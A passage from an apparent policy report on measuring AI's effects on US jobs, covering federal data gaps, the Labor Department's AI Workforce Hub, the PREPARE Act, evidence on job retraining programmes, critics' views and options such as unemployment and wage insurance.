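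So the 208,000 is best understood as a count of layoffs that companies chose to attribute to AI. It could be higher or lower than the number AI actually caused, and nobody has the data to correct it.

### What federal surveys can and cannot see

Suppose an accounting firm with ten bookkeepers starts using AI for invoices. Two of them leave and the firm does not replace them. The other eight spend less time entering data and more with clients. The table, based on Beech's review, illustrates the gaps by showing what the main federal sources would record.

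| Source | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households | Whether the people in its sample have jobs, with their age and occupation | It reaches too few people to give reliable figures for young bookkeepers |
| Current Employment Statistics, a monthly survey of employers | Two fewer jobs in accounting | Which occupation lost them, and how old the workers were |
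| Linked wage records at the Census Bureau | Where the two bookkeepers work next and what they earn | Their occupations, and anything from the last four to six months |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, published yearly | Fewer bookkeepers | The new tasks of the remaining eight |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, every two weeks | That the firm uses AI | How much it uses AI, and for what |

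No single one of these sources would show that the firm adopted AI, then stopped hiring and changed its bookkeepers' tasks, because that information is split across separate datasets. The Census Bureau holds both the survey answers about AI and the linked wage records, but Beech finds that nobody has joined them. Joining them would be one of the cheapest improvements available, because it needs no new survey questions. It would let researchers compare hiring at firms that adopt AI with hiring at similar firms that do not, although the adopters may have been growing faster anyway.

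Layoff notices have gaps too. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments rather than the federal government, and they leave out remote workers, contractors and people at small firms.

The American Time Use Survey records most paid work as a single activity, so adding a question about AI use would not be enough to measure changes task by task. The government would need a new approach, such as asking the same workers every year how many hours they spend on each task and whether they use AI for it. It has planned a time-use survey on AI for January 2027, which could help if it divides the working day into tasks.

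### Fewer answers and less trust

Better survey questions are of little use if people don't answer them. The share of households responding to the Current Population Survey fell from about 90% in 2013 to under 70% in 2025. A smaller sample makes the figures noisier, especially for small groups such as young people in one occupation. The results can also be biased if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. For example, people who have just lost their jobs and moved are hard to reach.

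Late answers from employers also lead to larger revisions, which have become a political problem. On 1 August 2025, after a weak jobs report that sharply reduced the estimates for the two previous months, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Axios reports that he accused her without evidence of rigging the data, and that economists across the political spectrum warned that interference could damage confidence in the figures. Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, instead blames the bureau's poor reputation on a large downward revision, after the 2024 election, to job growth under President Biden. He has promised to explain revisions more openly.

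The bureau routinely revises its early estimates as more complete records arrive. Firing the commissioner after bad news does more harm than the revisions, because it gives the next commissioner a reason to worry about publishing an unwelcome figure. An official finding that AI was displacing workers could be very unwelcome to this administration. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a figure since the firing. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, who told senators that the public needs to know that science drives the bureau's decisions.

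### The AI Workforce Hub

The administration's main answer to these gaps is the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub, which it has promised since the July 2025 AI Action Plan. The hub is supposed to publish regular analyses of how AI affects jobs.

The Labor Department's AI workforce hub had not opened by April 2026. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said it would open in "the coming months" and become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work" (FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026)). In July, the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page still used the future tense, although GovCIO Media described the hub that year as if it already offered tools and guidance. The department's page called the hub an "R&D lab" that would combine public and private data, and named 41 founding partners.

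The hub does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan called for it. But in August Sonderling told Axios that the department had signed data-sharing agreements with many technology companies, and he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. The reason, he said, was that "the government does not have the data".

He has a point, because an AI company can see within days that accountants have begun using its product for a new task, while a federal survey might take a year or more to add a question about it. Large employers know which jobs they have stopped filling. The department says many of these companies have never shared such data with the government.

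However, the companies have an interest in what the data show. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all sell or promote AI, and evidence that it destroys jobs could lead to taxes, regulation or lost customers. A company could mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to share. For example, it might report how many users say AI helps them but not how many customers bought it to avoid hiring. Companies can also be tempted to overstate how many jobs AI replaces, since a product that replaces expensive staff attracts investors. Beech warns more generally that private surveys of AI use may reflect the interests of the companies that conduct them.

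The data would be incomplete even if every company were impartial. OpenAI can see that someone used ChatGPT to reconcile accounts, but not whether that person's employer then left a bookkeeping job empty. The hub needs payroll records to find that out. It may be able to get some, because its partners include the payroll software companies UKG and Workday, as well as Walmart and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn. ADP, whose records the best-known study used, is not a partner. No labour union is a partner either, although Stockton said unions needed to be "at the table".

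Sonderling expects AI mostly to assist workers and create new jobs. He may be right, but his expectation is another reason for the hub to let outsiders check its work. He has promised to make the findings public. It would help more if the department also published the terms of the agreements, fixed in advance which figures each company would supply, and let independent researchers use the underlying data in a secure setting. The Stanford researchers have similar ties to ADP, which supports their lab and may review their paper to protect confidential information, but they disclose the relationship and publish the results by occupation every month.

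*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper that proposes ways for the hub to collect data, describes two risks of not knowing how AI affects jobs: governments may be unprepared if many people lose their jobs, and a shortage of skilled workers could slow the use of AI. Two of the hub's founding partners, Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, have also called for better labour data. Their task force included it among 19 recommendations published on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

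### What the PREPARE Act would add

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) would write much of this into law. Its Senate sponsors are Republicans Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper. A separate House bill would also give the hub a legal basis. AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025) shows that the Labor Department would have 90 days from enactment to establish the hub, and that the requirement would expire after four years. The hub would get no new money and would have to use existing research and training funds.

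The bill handles company data more carefully than a promise to publish findings would. Companies would still share data voluntarily, but the department could use it only for statistics, would have to keep it confidential, and could not pass it on for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. The department would also have to describe each source's gaps and possible biases, set common definitions, and develop ways to correct for some kinds of company being more likely to take part.

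This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a company could still decline to share anything embarrassing. The department would publish statistics at least every six months, unless the labor secretary decided that publishing them would hurt the goal of collecting data for the public more than help it. That exception is broad enough for a secretary to withhold bad news, and Congress could narrow it by requiring the secretary to explain the decision publicly.

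The Act would also add questions about AI to five federal surveys within a year, including the Current Population Survey and the American Time Use Survey. The questions would cover which tasks AI affects most, how often people use it, and whether it changes how long their work takes. Task-level research needs this information, and a government survey can collect it from people no technology company reaches. This part of the bill also provides no new money. Longer questionnaires cost more and can discourage people from answering, so the agencies might have to cut something else.

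Another provision would require employers to say in a WARN notice whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. They would also have to estimate in good faith, under Labor Department guidance, what percentage of the job losses AI caused. This would be better than collecting remarks from press releases, since every covered employer would answer the same questions. But the estimates would still come from the employers themselves, and would not cover jobs they stopped filling. The provision also doesn't require states to send the notices to the federal government.

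A pilot project at the Census Bureau might be more useful for jobs that nobody advertises. It would track how workers move between at least 15 detailed occupations that AI affects, which could show whether former bookkeepers become analysts or shop assistants. If the bureau found the project impractical, it could publish a report on the obstacles instead.

The bill's most original part is its forecasting plan. At least once a year, BLS or another body chosen by the secretary would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, meaning the forecaster sees a 60% chance that the true figure will fall inside it. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about nine out of every 15 ranges should contain the true figure.

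The department would later grade the forecasts with a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest opinion. The bill does not choose one, but a common rule for a 60% range adds the width of the range to five times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Say BLS forecasts that the number of bookkeepers will change by between −10% and +2%, and the number falls by 14%. The range is 12 points wide and the result is 4 points outside it, so the score is 12 + 5 × 4 = 32. A rival who forecast a change of between −20% and 0 would score 20. A forecaster who gave a range from −50% to +50% would be right but would score 100 because the range is so wide.

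Each forecast would be scored against a simple benchmark, such as a continuation of the past trend or a prediction by an AI model. Over time, Congress would learn whether the official forecasts were good enough to guide spending on training. The weak point is the secretary's power to adjust the scores for recessions, wars and other shocks, which would require judgement about what AI caused.

The PREPARE Act authorises about $22 million through 2030 for workshops, expert staff, tests of AI's abilities and data sharing with companies. That is little compared with the billions the government spends on job training, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. A later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), focuses on getting companies that develop or use AI to disclose workforce data voluntarily. The PREPARE Act is closer to what the White House requested in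 March, because it would ask workers and employers about tasks directly. With better measurement, the government could learn sooner who needs help and which skills are still worth teaching, though measurement would not by itself help people who have lost their jobs.

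## Does retraining help people who lose their jobs?

Training is the Framework's main answer to changes in the workforce, so the value of Section VI depends largely on whether training helps people find work and raises their pay. On average it does both, but only a little. In August 2026 the independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, combined 56 randomised American studies of job-training programmes. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* reports that people offered a place were two to three percentage points more likely to be employed and earned roughly $1,000 more a year, at a cost of about $13,000 each. Work Shift puts the earnings gain in the same review at $800. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

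Anthropic has an interest in this question because it sells AI that may displace some workers. Good news about retraining would probably suit the company better, since a government that trusted retraining would have less reason to tax or restrict AI, but the review concludes that existing programmes would likely fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic's model Claude helped extract the results from the 56 studies, so somebody outside the company should repeat that step.

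Results vary widely around the average. Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, had essentially no effect, while a few programmes raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, earned $48,000 in her last full year of work. She loses her job, earns $20,000 the next year, takes a six-month course and finds a job that pays $38,000. A programme that compares her pay before and after the course can report a gain of $18,000. But most people who lose a job eventually find another, with or without a course. If similar bookkeepers who did not train were earning $37,000 by then, the course added only $1,000 a year to Dana's pay, and she still earns $10,000 a year less than before she lost her job.

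Economists call the fall in earnings just before people enrol "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. It distorts the measured results of most training programmes because people usually look for training when their work has gone badly. Comparing trainees with people who did not enrol helps, but the trainees may be more determined or have worse prospects. In 1986 Robert LaLonde checked the usual statistical corrections against a randomised trial and found that they were often wrong. Assigning places by lottery avoids the problem because both groups then have, on average, the same dip and the same determination.

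The dip also makes WIOA's own records hard to interpret. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) found that successful outcomes came mostly from higher wages, which may only reflect earnings recovering from the dip. Many participants returned to their previous field. If AI is shrinking that field, they may soon need help again.

### The national trial of federal job programmes

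The best evidence on the federal system comes from a trial that the research firm Mathematica ran for the Labor Department. It covered programmes for low-income adults and laid-off workers in 28 randomly selected areas, under the law that preceded WIOA. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that the researchers randomly assigned more than 35,000 people to three groups between 2011 and 2013.

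| What the programmes offered | Share who took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services open to everyone, such as a room with computers and job listings | 34% |
| Basic services and help from staff, such as meetings with an adviser | 41% |
| Basic services, staff help and money for training | 50% |

Offering people money for training had no detectable effect on their employment or earnings over 30 months. Many people without the money trained anyway, paying for it themselves or using other grants, so the offer raised enrolment by only nine percentage points. Mathematica therefore calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

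Mathematica's best guess was that the training offer cost society about $5,000 per person, mostly because people earned less while they were in class. The loss was about $11,300 per laid-off worker and about $300 per person for other adults. These figures are very uncertain. People with the training offer earned about $3,750 less over 30 months than people with staff help alone. If the whole difference came from the extra 9% who trained, each of them would have lost about $42,000, nearly everything the average participant earned in that time. That is hard to believe, so chance probably explains much of the loss.

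The training could also pay off later. Mathematica calculated that a gain of just over $52 a quarter, lasting until the average participant reached 67, would have been enough to make the training worthwhile. Wage records for the third year showed gains of $105 to $199 a quarter, but the study was too small to rule out a true gain of zero.

Only 41% of people who trained for a specific occupation with the programmes' support found a job in it. About one in five left a course before finishing. Funding was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money.

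Help from staff had better results. It raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years according to wage records, or by $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys. This is a large gain for a service that gave people an average of only 27 more minutes with an adviser. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other jobseekers. National unemployment was about 8% at the time, and a French trial by Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that when jobs were scarce, some of the jobs taken by people who got help with their search would otherwise have gone to others.

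Even so, the trial suggests that Congress should be careful about how it adds AI to these programmes. Cutting advisers' hours to pay for AI courses would take money from the service with better evidence that it works.

### Workers who lost their jobs to trade

About three-quarters of the people in Mathematica's trial had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) served people who had recently lost steady jobs to imports or offshoring, a situation closer to the job losses AI might cause. It paid for training and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

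*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses a natural experiment in how the Labor Department ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The department assigned each group's application to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved more applications than others. If two furniture factories closed for similar reasons, the workers whose application went to a more lenient investigator had a better chance of getting help, largely by luck.

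Using Census Bureau data on about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that those who took up TAA gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. A third of the gain came from higher wages, and most of the rest from working more. In places with high unemployment, TAA also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

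However, the gain shrank every year, and by the tenth year there was no difference in annual earnings. Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete. One reason he gives is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. TAA was also expensive, at about $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits. He estimates an annual return of 0% to 9.1%, which he considers a lower bound because some approved workers never used the help.

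An earlier study by Peter Schochet and colleagues matched TAA participants with similar people who claimed unemployment benefits and found mostly negative results. But many of the TAA participants finished training during the 2008–09 recession, after the comparison group had already had a chance to find work. Hyman's method avoids this problem, so his estimate deserves more weight.

Even successful training may not restore a displaced worker's old income. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, explain that most of the loss comes from lower pay in the next job, not from the time out of work, and that federal programmes are too small to make up much of it. They also studied long-serving workers laid off in Washington State in the early 1990s. A year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women.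 Technical, maths and science courses had larger effects, while other courses did little. A 13% rise would take Dana from $37,000 to about $42,000, which is $6,000 less than her old salary.

### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from "sectoral" programmes, which prepare people for jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials with 6,465 participants. Most participants were Black or Hispanic, and few had a degree.

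| Trial | Who took part | Jobs they trained for | Earnings gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | Low-income adults | Mainly IT, health care, manufacturing and transport | 14% in year 2, 12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three providers | Low-income adults | IT, health care, construction and manufacturing | 29% in year 2 |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | Mostly Hispanic women | Health care, including nursing | None in year 2, while many were still studying; 15% in year 11 |
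| Year Up, several cities | People aged 18 to 24 with a high-school education | IT, business and finance | 39% in year 2, 34% in year 5 |

These programmes raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid work. WorkAdvance increased the share of people working in the industry they had trained for from 21% to 45%. It was important that the industry paid well. One WorkAdvance provider, St. Nick's Alliance in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. It got more of them into those jobs, but the jobs paid about the same as the work they would otherwise have done, so their earnings hardly changed.

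All the programmes screened applicants, usually for motivation and basic reading and maths. This did not bias the trials, because applicants had to pass the screening before entering the lottery. But the results apply only to people who can pass. Screening may also make employers more willing to interview someone without a degree.

Close ties with employers help a programme teach skills that local firms want. Firms often hesitate to teach these skills themselves, because a competitor can then hire the worker away. A sectoral programme can pay for the training instead, and a recognised certificate lets the worker take her skills to another employer. At Per Scholas, an IT training provider in New York, 54% of people offered a place earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of those not offered one.

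The programmes also help with problems that might make someone drop out, and often stay in touch after the person starts work. Support alone is probably not enough. Two WorkAdvance providers at first tried to place many people in jobs before training them. Their results seemed to improve after they switched to training people first, although the difference could be due to chance.

### What one programme cost and returned

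Per Scholas shows how good the return can be. The table uses WorkAdvance figures from Katz and colleagues, in 2018 dollars. The cost is what Per Scholas spent per person, minus the cost of similar services the comparison group used.

| Per person offered a place | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra earnings over five years | $28,661 |
| Net cost of the programme | $4,459 |
| Gain after costs | $24,202 |

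Every dollar spent returned about $6.40 in earnings. The earnings figure accounts for pay that people gave up while training, but not for any losses to other jobseekers who might have got the same jobs. If those losses cancelled half of the extra earnings, the gain after costs would still be almost $10,000.

St. Nick's cost more, at $7,527 per person, and had little effect on earnings. The two programmes followed the same basic model in the same city, so it is hard to predict from the model alone whether a new programme will work.

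### Why the gains are hard to copy

Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28%, but three health care evaluations found no detectable gain after three years. Katz and colleagues note that people offered places in those health programmes got little more training than the comparison group, and that the programmes seem to have prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. A new programme can therefore be labelled sectoral but lack the features that made the earlier ones work.

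Programmes can take years to win employers' trust and learn which skills employers are short of. Orrell, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, adds that small programmes can give people personal attention, and may fail if they simply expand. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence based sector training* (2023) is more hopeful that programmes such as Year Up can serve thousands more people, partly through shorter routes into work. Its authors include a Year Up employee, who knows the programme well but has a stake in its growth. Shorter courses would be cheaper, but might leave out some of the training that raised earnings.

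Screening also limits growth. Entry requirements exclude many of the people who most need help, but if a programme relaxes them to fill more places, more people may struggle with the course and employers may trust its graduates less. A programme ten times the size could also push down pay for IT support staff, because a city has only so many vacancies for them.

Despite these difficulties, new programmes may still be worth funding. Suppose each one performs like either Per Scholas, with a gain of $24,202 per person, or St. Nick's, with a loss of $7,527. Funding them would then break even if 24% succeeded. The real odds are unknown, but Congress could improve them by starting many small programmes, testing each one and expanding only those that work.

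### Apprenticeships

Apprentices already have an employer, so they avoid one of the main problems with training. Jacobs and Canedy found that WIOA participants in employer-led programmes, notably apprenticeships, had the highest success rate. In a 2012 study of registered apprenticeships in ten states, Debbie Reed and colleagues estimated that apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not taken part.

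This evidence is promising but weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because employers choose their apprentices and the people they choose might have done well anyway. A large randomised trial would be difficult because the government cannot make firms hire whoever wins a lottery. But it could randomly choose which firms receive a subsidy, then compare people who applied to those firms with people who applied to the others.

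Rachel Lipson, who advised the Biden administration on industrial policy, considers expanding apprenticeship one of the safer responses to AI. She points to France, which more than doubled participation to one million in five years with the help of large subsidies. But according to Work Shift's account of her 2026 paper, she warns that governments may pay for training that employers would have provided anyway, and that job-specific skills can become obsolete.

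### What carries over to AI?

People who lose office jobs to AI may have higher earnings to replace than most past trainees did. A shop assistant on $25,000 can gain a lot from a six-month course that leads to a $40,000 job in IT support. A financial analyst on $90,000 would take a large pay cut in the same job, and few six-month courses lead to work that pays what she used to earn. According to the Anthropic review, sectoral programmes were not meant for skilled professionals, who might have to retrain for years before earning as much as they once did. Training also had smaller effects for older workers in an international review of job programmes, according to CBS News.

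Some direct evidence on workers exposed to AI comes from Karen Ni of Harvard and her co-authors, who used WIOA records to compare trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) reports that displaced workers benefited even if their occupations were at risk of automation, though their gains were about a quarter smaller than those of workers from less exposed occupations. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The study was not randomised and mostly covers years before employers had much AI, so it provides little evidence about retraining after a large wave of layoffs.

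AI may also change the new occupation before a trainee reaches it. IT training produced some of the best results in the sectoral trials, but AI can now do much of the routine work that beginners are first hired to do. A programme that takes a year to design and another year to complete could prepare people for tasks that no longer exist. Per Scholas has dealt with a similar problem. It taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s, and its trainees had large earnings gains in both periods. But it had about a decade to make that change, and programmes may have less time to adapt to AI.

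Short AI literacy courses have even less evidence behind them. None of the trials above tested one, so their results should not be used to support one. Per Scholas trained people for 15 weeks and helped them find a job, whereas an AI literacy course may last only an hour. A short course could still help Dana keep a job that requires using AI. It is less likely to help her get a new job, because the certificate gives her no advantage if most applicants have the same one.

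Training also cannot create vacancies. If firms need fewer junior analysts, a better-trained applicant may get a job that would have gone to someone else. Lipson similarly says that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring caused by AI. Training works best when employers have jobs to fill but cannot find people with the right skills, so the government needs to know whether jobs or skills are lacking before it pays for courses.

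A review of TAA's lessons for AI, published by Equitable Growth (2026), recommends matching help to the scale of the disruption, delivering it quickly and avoiding complex approval procedures. Under TAA, workers had to wait while an investigator decided whether trade had caused their layoffs. Proving that AI had caused a layoff would often be harder. Helping all displaced workers, whatever the cause, would avoid that delay but cost more.

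Roodman and Massenkoff want governments and other funders to expand a leading programme quickly for one group of workers and measure the results carefully. Congress could do this with laid-off office workers now, while there are still few enough of them for a proper trial. If more people applied than the programme could take, it could admit them by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away for at least five years. A shorter follow-up could mislead, since Hyman found that the gains from TAA were large at first but had disappeared by the tenth year.

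## What do critics say is missing on job loss and economic mobility?

The Framework proposes AI training and research on how jobs are changing, but no help for people who train and still cannot find work. Several critics have pointed to this gap, although the most direct criticism of Section VI is mainly about schools.

### Hasty AI in schools

Simon Wang works on economic mobility at the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for investment in poorer communities. In an April 2026 article, he writes that the Framework falls short of what the country needs to protect workers from AI's disruption, but he does not specify what displaced workers should get. He mainly argues that if schools adopt AI too quickly, they could damage economic mobility, which is people's ability to raise their income over their lives or relative to their parents.

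| Wang's premise | How well he supports it |
|---|---|
| Section VI would push AI into schools quickly. | He quotes its requests for AI training and youth programmes. But these could also mean lessons about AI, and the Framework sets no timetable. |
| Chatbots make students dependent and weaken their thinking and writing. | He cites early research on high-school and college students. The Chinese study of unsupervised use supports him, but trials of AI tutors alongside teachers often found gains. |
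| Hasty use may widen the gaps between students. | He asserts this, and the studies conflict. |
| Students with weak foundations will struggle to learn new skills later. | He asserts this too. It is plausible, since most job courses require reading and maths, but nobody has yet followed AI users from school into adult training. |
| Employers reward people who build skills. | He takes this for granted. If AI lowers the pay for skilled work, even excellent schools may not protect mobility. |

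Wang concludes that letting AI into classrooms without guidance and support for teachers "puts an entire generation's career prospects in jeopardy". That goes well beyond the evidence, but he is right that the White House did not ask anyone to find out whether AI helps children learn. Section I of the Framework would require AI products to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but that would not show whether the products help children learn.

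In the same article, Wang welcomes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna that would tax the wealth of 938 billionaires at 5% a year, raising an estimated $4.4 trillion over a decade. In the first year, the bill would pay $3,000 to every adult and child in households with incomes of $150,000 or less, or $12,000 for a family of four. Wang presents the payments as relief from high living costs, though they would also reach many people who had lost jobs to AI.

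### Black workers and ownership

The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, which calls itself "America's Black think tank", is more concerned with who will own the businesses that profit from AI. A worker who learns to use AI may earn a higher wage, but any increase in the company's value goes to its owners. Danielle Davis Canty wrote the centre's brief on Black entrepreneurs, published 11 days after the Framework. In a later article, she argues that AI is already expanding what these entrepreneurs can do, and that the more important question is whether they can turn this into "ownership, scale, and lasting economic power" (Davis Canty, 2026).

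The Joint Center (2026) identifies four obstacles. Most AI courses are designed for engineers rather than small business owners, and access to broadband and computing power is unequal. Black-founded start-ups have recently received less than 0.5% of venture capital, and few Black entrepreneurs sit on the bodies that shape AI policy. The Washington Informer reports that Black Americans are 14.4% of the population but own only 3.3% of firms with employees. More than three million other Black-owned businesses have no employees. One of these owners might use AI to write a grant proposal in an evening, but she would still need money to hire people if she won the grant.

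The small-business help that the Framework requests could reach some of these owners, but its purpose is to spread the use of AI tools, which do not replace capital.

The centre also warns that the racial wealth gap could grow by $43 billion a year by 2045. Amsterdam News explains that this assumes AI will create hundreds of billions of dollars in household wealth, and that Black households will get about 38 cents of every new dollar, as they have in the past. This probably means 38 cents for every dollar that an equal share would bring, since 38% of all new wealth would far exceed their share of the population. If AI created $500 billion a year, an equal share would be about $72 billion, and Black households would fall about $45 billion short, close to the centre's figure. The estimate therefore applies an existing inequality to future wealth and does not measure any effect AI has already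 had.

The centre's strongest criticism of missing protections against discrimination is of the AI Action Plan and related executive orders. The Washington Informer applies the centre's analysis to the Framework and adds that the White House does not address how job displacement could affect Black workers. The centre wants states, cities, charities and companies to fill the gaps with practical training, local infrastructure and better access to capital, but federal preemption could block some state and city efforts.

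### What unions want

Unions have mostly criticised preemption and the lack of workplace protections, and have said much less about Section VI. The fullest response is a letter to Congress from the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and dozens of other groups, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories object that the Framework would severely limit states' power to regulate AI. They want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", protecting workers nationwide while letting states go further.

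The AFL-CIO supports training, but its president, Liz Shuler, argues that workers need more than skills. In a letter to Congress four months before the Framework, Shuler (2025) listed "skilling and training" among the federation's AI principles, along with privacy, transparency and civil rights. In a speech reported in Bloomberg Government's *Punching In*, she demanded that employers stop using AI to watch workers, take their data without consent or fire them by app. Completing an AI course does not give a bookkeeper more say if her employer uses software to decide whom to dismiss.

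Shuler blames both parties. She told Axios (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026) that elected officials had shown "a dearth of leadership" on putting workers first. Unions also see opportunities in AI because their members could build the data centres.

Stronger bargaining rights would let workers negotiate over how an employer introduces AI, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after their 2023 strike. But *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that those most exposed to AI are the least likely to. New rights would therefore do little for most office workers unless many more of them joined unions.

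### What the Framework contains and omits

The White House names youth development, skills training, new jobs and "expanded opportunities across sectors" as the ways for workers to share in AI's growth. Nearly all of these depend on workers having a job or being able to get one. The table compares the Framework with what already exists.

| Kind of help | In the Framework | Existing policy |
|---|---|---|
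| Income support | Nothing | State unemployment insurance |
| Notice of layoffs | Nothing | Larger employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, without saying whether AI was a cause |
| Wage insurance, which tops up pay after a worker takes a lower-paid job | Nothing | Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) included it for older workers, but takes no one who lost a job after June 2022 |
| Help with moving between jobs | AI training in existing support programmes, and research on changing tasks | Advice and some training through American Job Centers |
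| Bargaining rights | Nothing | General labour law |
| A share of AI profits | Nothing | Federal investment accounts for children, which hold only index funds |

The White House asked Congress to make sure that data centres do not raise households' electricity bills, but the Framework does not address lost wages. Since the White House was willing to protect people from one of AI's side effects, this omission looks more like a choice. That does not necessarily mean it opposes such help, as it may think existing programmes are enough.

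### The administration's reply

The administration does not expect widespread job losses. Keith Sonderling, now the confirmed labor secretary (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*), told Axios in August that he expected "more augmentation in jobs" and new jobs.

He may be right, and the payroll data so far show no mass displacement. But in the same interview he said the government lacks the data to track AI's effects, so his forecast is as uncertain as his critics' fears. His forecast is also only about the total number of jobs. If 50 bookkeepers in Ohio lose their jobs and a data centre in Texas hires 60 technicians, total employment rises by ten even though the bookkeepers have lost their income.

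Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the Framework. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) praises the Framework for helping workers adapt through training and support "rather than defaulting to alarmism about mass technological unemployment". That is a fair answer to people who want Congress to plan only for a world without work, but it does little to rebut the case for wage insurance or better unemployment benefits, which would also help workers adapt, even if AI displaced only a few of them. Castro's position also relies heavily on training, which on average has raised earnings only a little.

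Brookings considers AI literacy very important but "quite limited", because training alone does not create good jobs. The main alternatives would replace some of the income people lose or give the public a share of the earnings from AI.

### More generous unemployment insurance

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that unemployment insurance generally pays laid-off workers about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dana, the bookkeeper who earned $48,000, would get about $460 a week, or $12,000 in total, if her state's cap allowed it. Doubling the time limit would cost up to $12,000 more for her and up to $12 billion more for a million people like her. A financial analyst who earned $90,000 would need $865 a week to replace half her pay, which is more than most states allow.

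A major advantage of the programme is that nobody has to prove AI caused a layoff. Because the programme already exists, Congress could expand it faster than it could create a new one.

The usual objection to longer unemployment benefits is that people will look for work less urgently. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2021 study finding that jobseekers search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. However, Anthropic (2026) cites research finding that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches during the 2008 recession and the pandemic. Both findings can be true, because searching harder achieves less when employers have few vacancies. That is a good reason to lengthen benefits in a slump, but a weaker one for doing so permanently.

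Many states also run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, so better benefits would not help many of the young people who seem to be losing out on entry-level jobs.

### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a worker takes a new job, even if it pays much less. Wage insurance then replaces part of the lost pay. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. If Dana were old enough and moved from a $48,000 job to a $38,000 one, she would get $5,000 a year, or $10,000 over two years.

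The government can recover part of that money. If the payments persuaded Dana to start work ten weeks sooner, it would save about $4,600 in unemployment benefits and collect tax on ten more weeks of pay. Anthropic cites American evidence that savings like these can cover the programme's whole cost. It also notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so Congress should not count on the programme paying for itself.

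Economists worry that wage insurance encourages people to settle for bad jobs. Dynan and colleagues think the evidence from TAA is fairly reassuring, because eligible workers were more likely to find work and their long-run earnings were not notably different. Fairness is a harder problem, because two people may do the same job for $38,000, but only the one who used to earn more gets a payment. The economists suggest that a tax on employed workers could make the scheme more like ordinary insurance, since everyone would pay for protection they might need.

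As with retraining, Congress would have to choose between making workers prove that AI caused their layoffs and paying to cover everyone. A compromise would cover people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, worked in shrinking occupations or took especially large pay cuts. None of these versions would help someone who cannot find a new job.

### Taxes on AI use

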